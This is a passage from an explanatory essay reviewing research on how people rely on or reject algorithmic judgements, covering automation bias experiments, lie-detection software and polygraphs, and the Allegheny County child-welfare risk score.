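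De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that automation bias is more likely in diagnosis and algorithm aversion in forecasting. Logg's and Dietvorst's experiments fit this only partly. Logg's participants preferred algorithms for forecasting songs' chart positions, and Dietvorst's chose the model for a prediction task until they saw it make mistakes. Visible errors therefore seem to matter more than whether the task is forecasting. In the clinic, false positives are hard to see. If a flagged patient talks to a psychiatrist and comes to no harm, the nurse cannot tell whether the warning was wrong or the conversation helped.

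Complex tasks and time pressure also increase over-reliance. Confidence in their own skill can lead people to reject good advice, as it may have done with the security professionals, but experience doesn't reliably protect people from bad advice. Dratsch's experienced radiologists were harder to mislead than the beginners, but Mosier found in a later study that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission.

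### Blame, defaults, numbers and stereotypes

People may follow a machine because it seems to take over some of their responsibility. The engineer Mary Cummings calls this a "moral buffer" in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*. After the flights, Skitka's students answered a questionnaire about whether the aid had let them "off-load responsibility". The more strongly they agreed, the more false prompts they had followed (a correlation of 0.66) and the more unannounced events they had missed (0.44). But some may have been excusing mistakes they had already noticed.

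Following the machine can also protect people from blame, and those who expect this protection have a reason to follow the machine whether or not it is accurate. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to judge, as jurors might, a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When an AI system had recommended the standard treatment, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When it had recommended an unusual treatment, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave the standard treatment gained no similar protection.

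Defaults work by making it harder to disagree than to agree. Allegheny County, for example, requires call workers to get a supervisor's approval before overriding a score. In 2019, Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies of defaults, mostly in areas such as consumer choices, and found that people chose an option considerably more often when it was the default. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, but it varied widely. In Allegheny County, call workers still overrode many mistaken scores despite the extra step.

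A number also looks objective. In 2019 Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann found that people trusted algorithms more for tasks they considered objective, and that describing a task as measurable increased this trust. A score of 17 out of 20 may therefore seem a better basis for a decision than a mother's account of her week, even if the score rests on an official's past judgements. In Logg's weight-guessing experiment, participants who were better with numbers relied slightly more on the algorithm, so discomfort with mathematics does not explain the effect.

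A machine's assessment can look objective without looking fair. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) showed people profiles of loan applicants, assessments of their risk, and whether those assessments had proved right. Participants rated the same assessments as less accurate, less fair and harder to interpret when the researchers attributed them to a statistical model rather than a human analyst. The gap appeared as soon as participants saw one mistake, and it widened when the mistakes were biased against women. They rated a biased analyst about as highly as an unbiased model. But participants only rated the assessments and didn't decide on the loans, and a bank employee might consider a score unfair and still follow it.

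Decision-makers may also follow the machine mainly when it agrees with a stereotype. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this selective adherence and tested it in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, which other evidence contradicted. The prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert. In the second, they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

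The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence, so the evidence for it is one positive result and one null result. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination, but did not test this.

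The Dutch experiments' null result on automation bias is also narrower than it may seem. They tested whether people follow an algorithm more than they follow an expert, while Skitka and colleagues tested whether people follow an aid against better evidence. Someone who believes both the algorithm and the expert too readily would show no bias in the Dutch experiments, but could still wrongly disbelieve the teacher.

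### Machines that claim to know your mind

People sometimes trust a machine even about their own thoughts. In *Empirical neuroenchantment*, Ali, Lifshitz and Raz (2014) invited 58 students to try a "brain scanner" made of medical scrap and an old salon hair dryer. Each student thought of two numbers, a colour and a country, wrote them down and hid the note in a pocket. The experimenter learned the answers with a magician's trick, and a computer then displayed them as if it had read the student's mind.

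Real devices cannot do this. They recognize only responses to stimuli or tasks that their designers chose in advance, as *Several inaccurate or erroneous conceptions and misleading propaganda about brain-computer interfaces* (2024) explains. Yet 76% of the students believed in the scanner. So did about 65% of the 26 who had taken a course on brain imaging with Raz, even though he had repeatedly taught them that mind-reading was impossible and had told them he used to perform as a mentalist.

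The students had some reason to believe the machine. It had just displayed four facts that apparently nobody else knew, and Ali and colleagues accept that trusting specialists in a university laboratory may be reasonable. The display also matched what the students knew, so they never had to choose between the machine and their own knowledge.

In *Emulating Future Neurotechnology Using Magic* (2022), Olson, Cyr and colleagues convinced 59 participants that a sham machine could infer their preferences and detect their errors. Many laughed in amazement or called it "cool", according to *People thought an AI was brilliantly analyzing their personalities* (2023). The machine then reported that each participant's brain had a positive or negative attitude towards charity, but the researchers had chosen the attitude at random. About 80% offered reasons why the report might be true, and their stated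 attitudes moved towards it, but their donations did not change.

In an earlier experiment, Olson and other researchers told participants that a machine would put a number into their heads. The participants chose the number themselves, but some described "some kind of force" or felt drawn to a number, according to Boing Boing's *Scientist uses magic (and psychology) to implant thoughts and read minds* (2016). If a machine can make people doubt that they chose a number themselves, their agreement with a machine's report about them is weak evidence that the report is right.

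Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, studied 1,305 people's belief in predictions of their own choices across four studies. In the main task, participants saw two boxes and could take both or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that the participant would take both. The researchers told participants that the AI had already made its prediction and that the contents could no longer change. Taking both boxes thus always paid a dollar more than taking Box B alone. Still, between 41% and 45% of participants took only Box B, compared with 15% to 26% when a random device had determined its contents.

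Someone may give up the dollar because they treat their choice as a sign of what the AI predicted. On this reasoning, if the AI has a chance *p* of predicting correctly, Box B alone is worth 3*p* dollars on average and both boxes are worth 1 + 3(1 − *p*), so Box B alone is better only if *p* is more than two thirds. Participants estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, below that threshold, and their estimates were similar whether they took one box or both. Belief in the machine's accuracy therefore doesn't fully explain their behaviour. Naito and Shirado think that people also differ in how closely they follow their own expectations of what they will do.

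The effect weakened but persisted when the AI's predictions failed. The AI predicted in all five rounds that participants would take both boxes, and 31% still took only Box B in the last round. The effect also occurred with human predictors. In written scenarios about matters such as a job interview, participants gave up a sure gain in 27% of choices when an AI had made the prediction, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when there was no prediction.

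### What reduces over-reliance

A useful remedy should make people reject the machine's wrong reports but not its correct ones. Some obvious remedies have failed. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, alone or in pairs, on the flight simulator. Working in pairs made no difference to the number of errors, nor did adding the word "Verify" to every message from the aid. Students with ordinary instructions followed an average of 3.84 of six false prompts. Those told to check every message followed 3.31, a difference that may be due to chance. Students who also learned about automation bias followed 2.59, but this training did not reduce the number of events they missed.

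Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that training and new procedures do not address every cause of what looks like over-reliance. For instance, a person may miss a problem because an alerting system has changed how they search for it, not because they trust the system too much.

Holding people accountable has reduced automation errors in some experiments. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students who expected to justify their accuracy or overall performance made fewer of these errors than students who did not. But Mosier, Skitka and Heers found no significant effect when they made professional pilots accountable. The pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway.

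Another remedy is to have people make their own judgement before they see the machine's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and other ways of slowing people down on 199 participants who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when each suggestion came with an explanation from the start, but they liked the designs less. But in 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who first recorded a provisional finding agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. A nurse who writes down her impression before she sees the score may therefore be more likely to reject correct scores as well as wrong ones.

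In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explaining an AI's recommendations made people more likely to accept them, whether or not they were correct. Romeo and Conti also conclude that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. But in a 2023 study using mazes, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that an explanation reduced over-reliance if it made the AI's answer much easier to check. By that standard, an explanation such as "high risk because of a past overdose" helps a nurse if it leads her to ask about the overdose. Otherwise, it may only make the score more persuasive.

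Letting people adjust an algorithm's output can reduce their aversion to using it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some participants adjust a model's forecasts by a few points. About three quarters of them chose to use the model, compared with about a third of those who couldn't change its forecasts. People may be more willing to use a good machine report if they can correct it slightly, though some of their corrections will make it worse.

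Stating a machine's accuracy can help people decide how far to rely on it. In 2019 Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach found that people followed a model more when they read that it was more accurate, but the stated accuracy mattered less once they had seen how well the model performed. An earlier study by Skitka combined stated accuracy with equal access to the facts. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer indicated a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated a fire in the other. For each of 18 decisions, they read how reliable the computer and the gauges were. They generally followed whichever was more reliable, and they showed no significant preference for the computer when the two were equally reliable.

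The students in the simulator also had accurate gauges, and knew that these were always right. They followed most of the false prompts anyway, perhaps because they didn't look at the gauges before pressing the button. Skitka concluded that people usually make this error because they fail to check other evidence, not because they check it and then discount it. If so, a warning about suicide risk should appear beside the patient's own answers and the entries behind the score, with an estimate of how often such warnings are right. Unlike Skitka's students, the nurse would still have no figure for the reliability of the other source, the patient. None of these experiments replaced the gauge with a person who might be mistaken, frightened or lying.

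## Do people accept a machine's verdict that someone is lying?

Lie-detection experiments replace the flight simulator's gauge with a person. One participant makes a statement, software classifies it as true or false, and another participant decides whether the first is lying.

Without software, people are only slightly better than chance at detecting lies. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), a test of language models as lie detectors, cites an average human accuracy of about 54%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Police officers are not much better than anyone else. Many people also rely on supposed signs of lying, such as averted eyes, that are of little use.

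People call statements true more often than false, so they recognize honest statements better than lies. According to the communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory of 2014, this happens because listeners ordinarily believe what they hear without asking whether it might be false. They become suspicious only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to deceive, a contradiction, or a warning from a third party. This habit usually serves them well, since most people lie rarely and a few prolific liars account for much of the lying. It also keeps them from making false accusations, which hurt the accused and can damage the accuser's reputation.

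A machine's verdict of "lie" is a warning from a third party, so under Levine's theory it could be enough to make a listener suspicious.

### The polygraph

The polygraph dates from the 1920s and has changed little since. It records blood pressure, pulse, breathing and sweat while an examiner asks questions and looks for stronger reactions to some than to others. The psychologist David Lykken argued that the device records only bodily responses and that no set of responses is unique to lying, according to an obituary by the Federation of American Scientists. A frightened person telling the truth may react as a liar would. Lykken did think the polygraph could help investigate particular crimes, where a suspect may react to a detail that only the culprit would recognize.

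In 2003, the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the evidence on polygraphs. It concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident could tell lies from truth at rates well above chance, though far from perfectly. But it found the polygraph too inaccurate for screening employees. In its example, a test strict enough to catch eight of ten spies among 10,000 employees would also flag about 1,600 loyal ones.

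According to FAS (2021), JASON, a group of scientists who also advise the government, took the same view of screening. It called another technique, voice stress analysis, "useless". JASON joked that a cardboard box covered in foil would be far cheaper and could still make people more truthful if they believed it was a lie detector. The students' belief in a brain scanner made from a hair dryer suggests that there is some truth in the joke.

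Polygraph screening continued anyway. An older MIT Technology Review estimate puts it at more than 2.5 million screenings a year. American courts rarely admit the results as evidence.

### An experiment with 2,040 judges

Newer software looks for signs of lying in what people write or say. Von Schenk and colleagues used the text classifier described earlier to test whether people would accuse someone on a machine's advice. Each of 2,040 judges read one stranger's account of weekend plans, decided whether it was true, and earned 50p for a correct answer. The judges knew that half the statements were lies and that the writer was guaranteed a bonus only if the judge made no accusation.

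The researchers divided the judges at random into four groups of 510. The first group worked without the algorithm. The second always saw the algorithm's verdict, either "true statement" or "false statement". Judges in the third group could buy the verdict for 5p. The fourth group received the same offer, but anyone who tried to buy got a refund and a message that the verdict was unavailable.

| Condition | Judges who accused | Liars accused | Honest authors accused | Correct judgements |
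|---|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 19% | 40 | 58 | 46% |
| Verdict shown to all | 30% | 94 | 61 | 56% |
| Verdict for sale | 32% | 83 | 79 | 51% |
| Verdict for sale, then blocked | 23% | 55 | 63 | 48% |
| Always following the algorithm | 64% | 206 | 120 | 67% |

*Each row covers 510 statements, 255 of them lies. The counts follow from the published percentages.*

Judges without the algorithm accused only 19% of authors, although they knew half were lying. Most of their accusations were wrong. When everyone saw the verdict, judges caught more than twice as many liars and accused only three more honest authors. By that measure, they used the machine rather well. If they had always followed it, more of them would have earned the 50p, but they would have accused almost half the honest authors.

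In this group, 87% of judges agreed when the algorithm classified a statement as true, but only 40% accused the author when it classified a statement as a lie. In the third group, about a third of the judges paid for the verdict. Among these buyers, 85% of those who saw "false statement" accused the author, compared with 6% of those who saw "true statement".

Among judges who bought the lie detector's verdict and received it, 58% made an accusation. This high rate must come mostly from seeing the verdict, rather than from suspicious people being more likely to buy it. In the blocked condition, where buyers did not receive the verdict, 28% of the judges who had tried to buy it made an accusation, compared with 21% of those who had not, a difference that may be due to chance. Learning that a lie detector existed also had little effect, since the accusation rate in the whole blocked group was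 not significantly higher than in the group without the algorithm.

The blocked condition does not rule out the possibility that buyers were already more willing to trust an algorithm. Suppose that 31% of the judges who saw the verdict unasked would have bought it, and that they accused 85% of the authors whom the algorithm flagged, while the other judges ignored the verdict and accused at their usual rate of about 20%. Together they would accuse 0.31 × 0.85 + 0.69 × 0.20, or 40%, of the flagged authors, which is the rate the researchers observed. Von Schenk and colleagues make a similar calculation for all verdicts together and infer that the judges who would not have asked disregarded the algorithm completely. If so, asking for a verdict may not make anyone more likely to follow it. An experiment could test this by recording who wants the verdict and then showing it to everyone.

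Judges were more likely to request the verdict if they thought the algorithm would do the task better than they or an average person would, and if they expected it to make few false accusations. How guilty they said they would feel about a wrong accusation made no difference. This counts somewhat against the idea that judges who requested the verdict mainly wanted a "moral buffer", though people may not recognize or report such a motive.

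### When people can overrule the score

In an earlier experiment, people had more freedom and made almost no use of the machine. For *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (2020), Kleinberg and Verschuere collected 1,640 accounts of plans for the coming week, some true and some invented. Software that counted types of words classified 69% of a test sample correctly. The researchers asked 586 people to rate the same accounts on a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive). For one group, the slider started in the middle. For a second, it started at the software's score and could be moved anywhere. A third group could move it at most 10 points from the score.

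| | Correct overall | Lies caught | True accounts recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 69% | 76% | 60% |
| Judges alone | 50% | 24% | 78% |
| Judges free to overrule the score | 51% | 25% | 76% |
| Judges limited to 10 points | 67% | 60% | 74% |

The judges who could overrule the software agreed with it on 47% of the accounts, the same rate as the judges who had never seen its scores. The third group did better largely because the rules kept their ratings close to the software's.

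Kleinberg and Verschuere had hoped that people would notice things that word-counting software cannot detect, such as a traveller's plan to take the London Underground from Stansted Airport, which has no Underground station. But the accounts were about private plans, such as a brother's wedding, and the judges knew nothing about the people who wrote them. The judges did not help even when the software's score was close to 50-50. A nurse or border officer who can check a file and ask a question has more to contribute than these judges had.

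People might also reject a score because they don't know how accurate the software is or how confident it is in a given case. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* gave participants both pieces of information. Each of the 373 participants judged ten accounts of an operation, a car accident or a missed deadline, and read why the author might have lied, for instance to get more money from an insurer. Beside each account was a score from −50 (a lie) to +50 (true), with scores further from zero meaning greater confidence. The researchers made up the scores so that the fictitious AI was right 54% of the time for some participants and 89% for others, and told participants the figure.

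Participants' own ratings on the same scale were closer to the accurate AI's scores than to the inaccurate AI's, but participants were reluctant to accept either AI's verdict that someone was lying. On average, their ratings were 19 points closer to the "true" end than the AI's score when it indicated a lie, but only 5 points closer to the "lie" end when it indicated the truth. The more strongly the accurate AI's score indicated a lie, the further participants' ratings were from it, although the researchers had expected people to accept an accurate AI more readily when it was confident.

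Part of this pattern could come from the scale itself. Someone who ignores the AI and rates every account at +10 is 15 points away from a hesitant accusation at −5 and 55 points away from a confident one at −45. But that person would also be further from a confident "true" score of +45 than from a weaker one of +15. Participants as a group departed from "true" scores by about the same amount however confident the AI was, so confident accusations in particular put them off.

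Participants' changes made the accurate AI's scores worse. The AI had an AUC of 0.90, while participants who had seen its scores had an AUC of 0.76. Given 100 pairs of one lie and one true account, the AI would pick out the lie in 90 pairs and the participants in 76. AUC depends only on how the accounts rank, so it would have stayed at 0.90 if everyone had toned down the scores in the same proportion. Participants must therefore have changed the ranking. The inaccurate AI had an AUC of 0.54 and participants who had seen its scores had 0.57, a difference that may be due to chance.

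Participants who saw the accurate AI's scores still did far better than those who saw the inaccurate AI's, so unlike Kleinberg and Verschuere's judges, they did not ignore the machine. Those who thought they could spot lies better than the AI tended to depart further from its scores.

### Why some people follow the verdict and others don't

In all these experiments, people who received a machine's verdict without asking for it resisted accusations. Where researchers compared the two verdicts directly, participants accepted "true" more readily than "lie". This fits truth-default theory, though a machine's warning is a rather weak prompt for suspicion. The major exception is the minority who paid to see the verdict.

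Some of the apparent disagreement between the results may also come from how participants had to answer. Von Schenk's judges could only accuse or not accuse, so a half-persuaded judge had to choose a side. In the experiment with the fictitious AI, judges answered on a slider and could go halfway. Someone who sees a score of −45 and answers −25 still thinks the account is probably a lie. This answer counts as a 20-point departure from the AI's score, but in von Schenk's experiment it would have been an accusation.

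Unlike a yes-or-no verdict, a confidence score shows how unsure the software is, but people may find a very high score arrogant on a question they see as a matter of human judgement. It is unclear from the experiments which format leads people to accept more accusations, because they also differed in the statements, the payments and the accuracy of the software.

Concern for the accused explains only part of people's reluctance to accept a machine's accusation. In von Schenk's experiment, an accusation could cost the statement's author money. The participants who saw the fictitious AI's scores also resisted its accusations, though they had no reason to think their ratings would affect anyone. They may have carried over a habit from ordinary life, where calling someone a liar has consequences, or they may have trusted their own judgement more than the AI's.

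Whether this reluctance is a mistake depends on how common lies are. It cost the judges money because half of the statements were lies. But where few people lie, most of the people such software flags are honest, as the earlier calculation showed, so it is right to hesitate before accusing them.

The people who asked for the verdict are more worrying, because they nearly always made the accusation even though 37% of the algorithm's accusations were false. An officer who consults a lie detector only when a traveller seems suspicious may resemble them. She could argue that a flag is more likely to be correct for the people she suspects, because liars are more common among them than among travellers in general. That is true only if her suspicions are better than chance, and research on human lie detection gives little reason to assume they are.

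### How accurate the software is now

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 years of attempts to detect lies automatically from text or transcripts. Across 3,653 models, the pooled average accuracy was 74.4% when half of the statements were lies. Trained people who score transcripts against checklists of verbal signs reach about 70%, and unaided people reach 54%. Loconte and colleagues see a ceiling at 70 to 75% that newer techniques have not exceeded.

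The models' accuracy improves less than it should when either truths or lies are much more common. When 90% of statements were of one kind, the models averaged 83.6% accuracy, below the 90% they would have scored by always giving the more common answer.

Models were also about five percentage points less accurate when tested on a different dataset from their training data than models tested on held-back parts of the same dataset. Only 24% of the models in the review were tested on a different dataset. Even that test may be easier than real use, because a second collection of hotel reviews is more like the first than an asylum interview is. About 42% of the research reports concerned fake reviews, and 82% used English. Estimated accuracy was 80.5% for data from online experiments and 62% for data from in-person experiments, though the second figure is very uncertain. Loconte and colleagues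 suggest that accuracy is higher for online studies because they supply more text for training.

The labels are often doubtful too. Only about one report in eight used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, such as descriptions of a video they had also seen. In about a quarter, the researchers inferred who was lying, sometimes from annotators' impressions, even though people are poor at spotting lies.

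Large language models have not so far proved better at detecting lies than earlier methods. In the review, their estimated accuracy was 78.7%, compared with 79.9% for older statistical methods and 83.4% for smaller language models such as BERT, the type von Schenk and colleagues used. The researchers' adjustments put these estimates above the overall average, so they are useful mainly for comparing the methods with each other. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that results depend heavily on the model and on what the statements are about.

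The evidence on large language models comes from only 12 reports, and the examples that Loconte and colleagues name, such as GPT-4.5 and Llama 2, are far behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models may do better, but Loconte and colleagues attribute the limit on accuracy more to weak data than to weak models. A model that checked a traveller's story against flight records could be much more accurate, but it would be checking facts rather than looking for signs of lying in the wording.

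### The Pentagon's search for a better lie detector

Governments have often adopted lie detection before anyone showed that it worked. Richard Glover describes one case in The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work* (2026). Between 2007 and 2013, the US Transportation Security Administration spent $900 million training airport staff to spot possible terrorists by 94 criteria, including very brief facial expressions. Critics objected that the agency had not validated the method, and the programme led to racial profiling. According to the article's headline, AI is also no better than people at spotting liars, but the results that Loconte and colleagues pooled contradict this for written statements in research settings.

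The US Defense Department widened its polygraph programme to other techniques in 2007, under the name "credibility assessment". According to FAS's *DoD Adds “Credibility Assessment” to Polygraph Program* (2007), the term covers methods that test "the agreement between an individual's memories and statements". Even a perfect device would therefore not flag an honest mistake, such as an asylum seeker giving the wrong age because he does not know it.

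EyeDetect, made by the Utah company Converus, infers deception from a person's pupils and eye movements while they answer questions on a screen. Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization* reports that trials at the Defense Intelligence Agency had mixed results, but that the Pentagon later commissioned its own algorithm and Congress added $3 million for the research in 2023. As of 2025, no federal directive authorized officials to use scores from such systems when deciding on security clearances. According to The Intercept (2023), a member of Converus's advisory board said in 2020 that he did not use the system because its database was small and came mostly from one laboratory.

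*Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a request for $30.3 million over five years for "Polygraph Next". Congress had not approved the request by late September. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs background checks for the federal government, wants to vet staff and look for insider threats using sensors that don't touch the person and AI that scores the readings. Companies have built prototypes that measure heart and breathing rates with ordinary cameras, or track head movements and the temperature of facial skin. But these measure largely the same kind of thing as the old polygraph, so Lykken's objection applies to them too. If no bodily response is unique to lying, better sensors and scoring can't detect one.

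*Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes related criticisms that several researchers made to MIT Technology Review. Sophie van der Zee of Erasmus University in Rotterdam said of lie detectors, "if you know how it works, you can beat it." The law professor Marion Oswald feared that officials would use the new devices more as a psychological prop than as a scientific tool. JASON had the same use in mind for its cardboard box, and it depends on whether employees believe in the machine, regardless of its accuracy. The request came while the Pentagon was using polygraphs to look for the sources of press leaks. The Pentagon had recently tested about 50 Joint Staff officers.

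The agency has since narrowed its account of the project. In *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, Sternstein (2026) describes slides she had obtained showing that, as of July, the Pentagon was preparing AI tools to judge trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. When she asked about criticism from scientists, lawyers and AI auditors, the agency replied that its current polygraph research does not involve generative AI, large language models, or analysis of voices or facial expressions, but that it would keep watching those technologies. It did not address other models in the slides, which scan speech and writing for patterns of deception.

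## Do social workers and police follow risk scores over what people tell them?

In the lie-detection experiments, people who wrongly rejected the software's verdict lost at most a small payment. A child protection worker who wrongly dismisses a call may leave a child in danger, and one who wrongly acts on it sends an investigator to question an innocent family. Police officers take similar risks when they decide how closely to protect a woman who has reported her partner. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software usually scores a family before any official has heard from the parents. In Spain, software rates the danger a woman faces largely from her own answers.

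### What goes into the Allegheny score

Allegheny County has used its Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help call workers decide whether to investigate an allegation of neglect. Call workers don't use the score for allegations of abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate. According to a 2024 review by the county's Department of Human Services, the developers searched about 800 facts in the records of nearly 77,000 past calls for the ones that best predicted what happened to the children.

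The county later stopped predicting further calls, because people may call again for reasons other than serious abuse or neglect. The tool now predicts only removal, which means that a judge orders officials to take the child from the home within two years. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score more loosely as the likelihood that a child will experience harm. But removal is a judge's decision, and a mistreated child whom nobody reports is not removed. At the end of October 2026, the page still described the tool as in use.

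A call worker writes down the allegation, looks up the family in the county's database and recommends whether to investigate. The worker runs the tool only after making that recommendation. Under the rules in the 2024 review, investigation is the default if the score is 18 or more out of 20 and the household has a child under 16. Closing the case is the default if the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven. In both cases, the screen displays a label such as "high-risk protocol" instead of the number. A supervisor makes the final decision and can override either default.

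The parents have usually not spoken to the county by this point. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), only 0.4% of 79,725 neglect calls came from people reporting their own situation. Most came from agencies, relatives, schools, the police and other outsiders, and one in eight was anonymous. Parents first get to speak when an investigator arrives, unless a supervisor has sent someone for a preliminary visit, for instance because a child is under four. Investigators never see the score, so it cannot directly make them less willing to believe the parents.

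### A software fault that tested the workers

During the tool's first year and a half, a fault entered some facts about families into the calculation as zeros. This made some of the scores workers saw wrong, usually by a little and sometimes by a lot. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated the scores the model should have produced and compared them with the workers' decisions. If the workers had simply followed the scores on their screens, families with the same displayed score would have been equally likely to be investigated, whatever their correct scores.

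Workers caught many scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were underestimated, compared with 15% of the others in that range, which suggests that the workers' choices were more than luck.

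Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the cases that the screen marked as mandatory and 57% of those it marked wrongly, compared with about 45% of all cases. Some of the wrongly marked families may have had correct scores just below the threshold, or callers may have made alarming allegations about them. But De-Arteaga and colleagues also found no clear sign that workers corrected overestimates below the top range.

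Access to the underlying records probably let workers notice the faulty scores. The fault put zeros into the calculation but left the county's database intact, so a worker who opened it could see history that was missing from the score. The workers had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than the decisions of senior workers who had done the job without the tool. As the senior workers leave, the county may lose some of its ability to notice a faulty score.

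The screen showed no reasons for a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that listing the facts behind each score might have exposed the false zeros, but might also have led workers to think they didn't need to open the records.

The "correct" score in this study is only the score the model would have produced from the right data. Workers showed that they could notice a miscalculation, but this doesn't show whether they could notice when a correctly calculated score was wrong about a particular family.

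### Why workers disagree with the score

For *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), researchers watched and interviewed 13 Allegheny call workers and supervisors. A common complaint was that the score leaves out the allegation itself. One worker said it would leave out even a caller's report that "Dad killed Mom in front of the kids."

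In one case, a mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The tool labelled the family low-risk, but the worker wanted to investigate because the allegation was serious and an earlier caller had made a similar one. Another family scored 20, but the worker wanted to close the case because the child was already in custody. Both cases resemble Meehl's broken-leg example.

Meehl also wanted someone to count how often such exceptions turn out to be right. Cheng and colleagues found that the tool alone would have predicted the outcomes it was trained on more accurately than the workers' decisions did. But the workers' lower accuracy is hard to interpret, because they said they were asking whether a child was safe, and a child can be in danger today without being removed over the next two years.

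Some of their objections were based on guesswork. Most of those interviewed thought the tool scored poor families too high, because public records cover the use of public health services but not visits to private therapists. The county reported that receiving benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families. Its review also cites interviews with workers who did not know what data the tool used and reran it with altered details to find out.

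Workers in Douglas County, Colorado, paid even less attention to a similar tool. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of meetings about 207 reports of mistreatment. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see a score, and those teams looked at it only after discussing the case. The researchers found two decisions that changed because of a score, both towards further action. One worker who was surprised by a score said, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think." Workers called middling scores useless, welcomed scores that matched their own judgement and explained away those that did not.

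The transcripts also show that the workers trusted statements from police officers and health workers but repeatedly doubted young children and divorcing adults. So a worker who overrides a score may be siding with a nurse or a teacher rather than with the family. The study did not test how often the workers' doubts were justified, though a parent fighting for custody does have a motive to exaggerate.

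### Fairness and errors

Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with an imaginary policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more.

| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Tool alone (imaginary) | 71% | 51% | 20 |

The county has never let the tool decide alone. Most other thresholds would have produced a smaller gap than 15 did, but the workers' gap was smaller than the tool's at every threshold from 10 to 20. The workers mostly said they weren't trying to favour either group. They discounted scores that seemed to reflect a long history with public services, which is more common among Black families.

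Rittenhouse and colleagues asked whether the tool had made workers' decisions more equal. Two of the three researchers, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract and still work with the county, as the paper discloses. Before the tool, calls about Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than calls about White children. The gap then shrank by 3.3 points. Among families with the highest scores, it shrank by 6 points, or 65%. The researchers credit the default with leaving less room for individual workers' biases.

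The two results are compatible. Workers with the tool treated the groups more equally than workers had without it, and more equally than the tool would have alone. The overall improvement partly faded in later years but lasted among high-risk families. The county's 2024 review cites a draft of the Rittenhouse paper in which the gap among high-risk families fell by 83%, a larger drop than the published paper reports.

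Rittenhouse and colleagues also estimated how often workers made mistakes. They counted a closed case as a false negative if a child from that household entered foster care within six months. They used two definitions of a false positive, because an investigation may help a family even if no child is removed.

| Share of all neglect calls | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
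|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, but a child was removed within six months | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Investigated, but no child was removed within six months | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigated, but no allegation was substantiated | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

All the rates in the table fell. Over the same period, false positives rose for abuse calls, where the score isn't used, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the improvement in the lower two rows. Abuse calls can't provide the same check on the top row, because the county investigates all of them.

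Among families with the highest scores, however, the share investigated without a removal went up, as one would expect when the default is to investigate more of them. Rittenhouse and colleagues think the extra investigations were probably justified, since they found severe cases that workers used to miss and may have brought some families help. But they acknowledge that they don't know how much an investigation burdens a family.

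### Experiments with real cases

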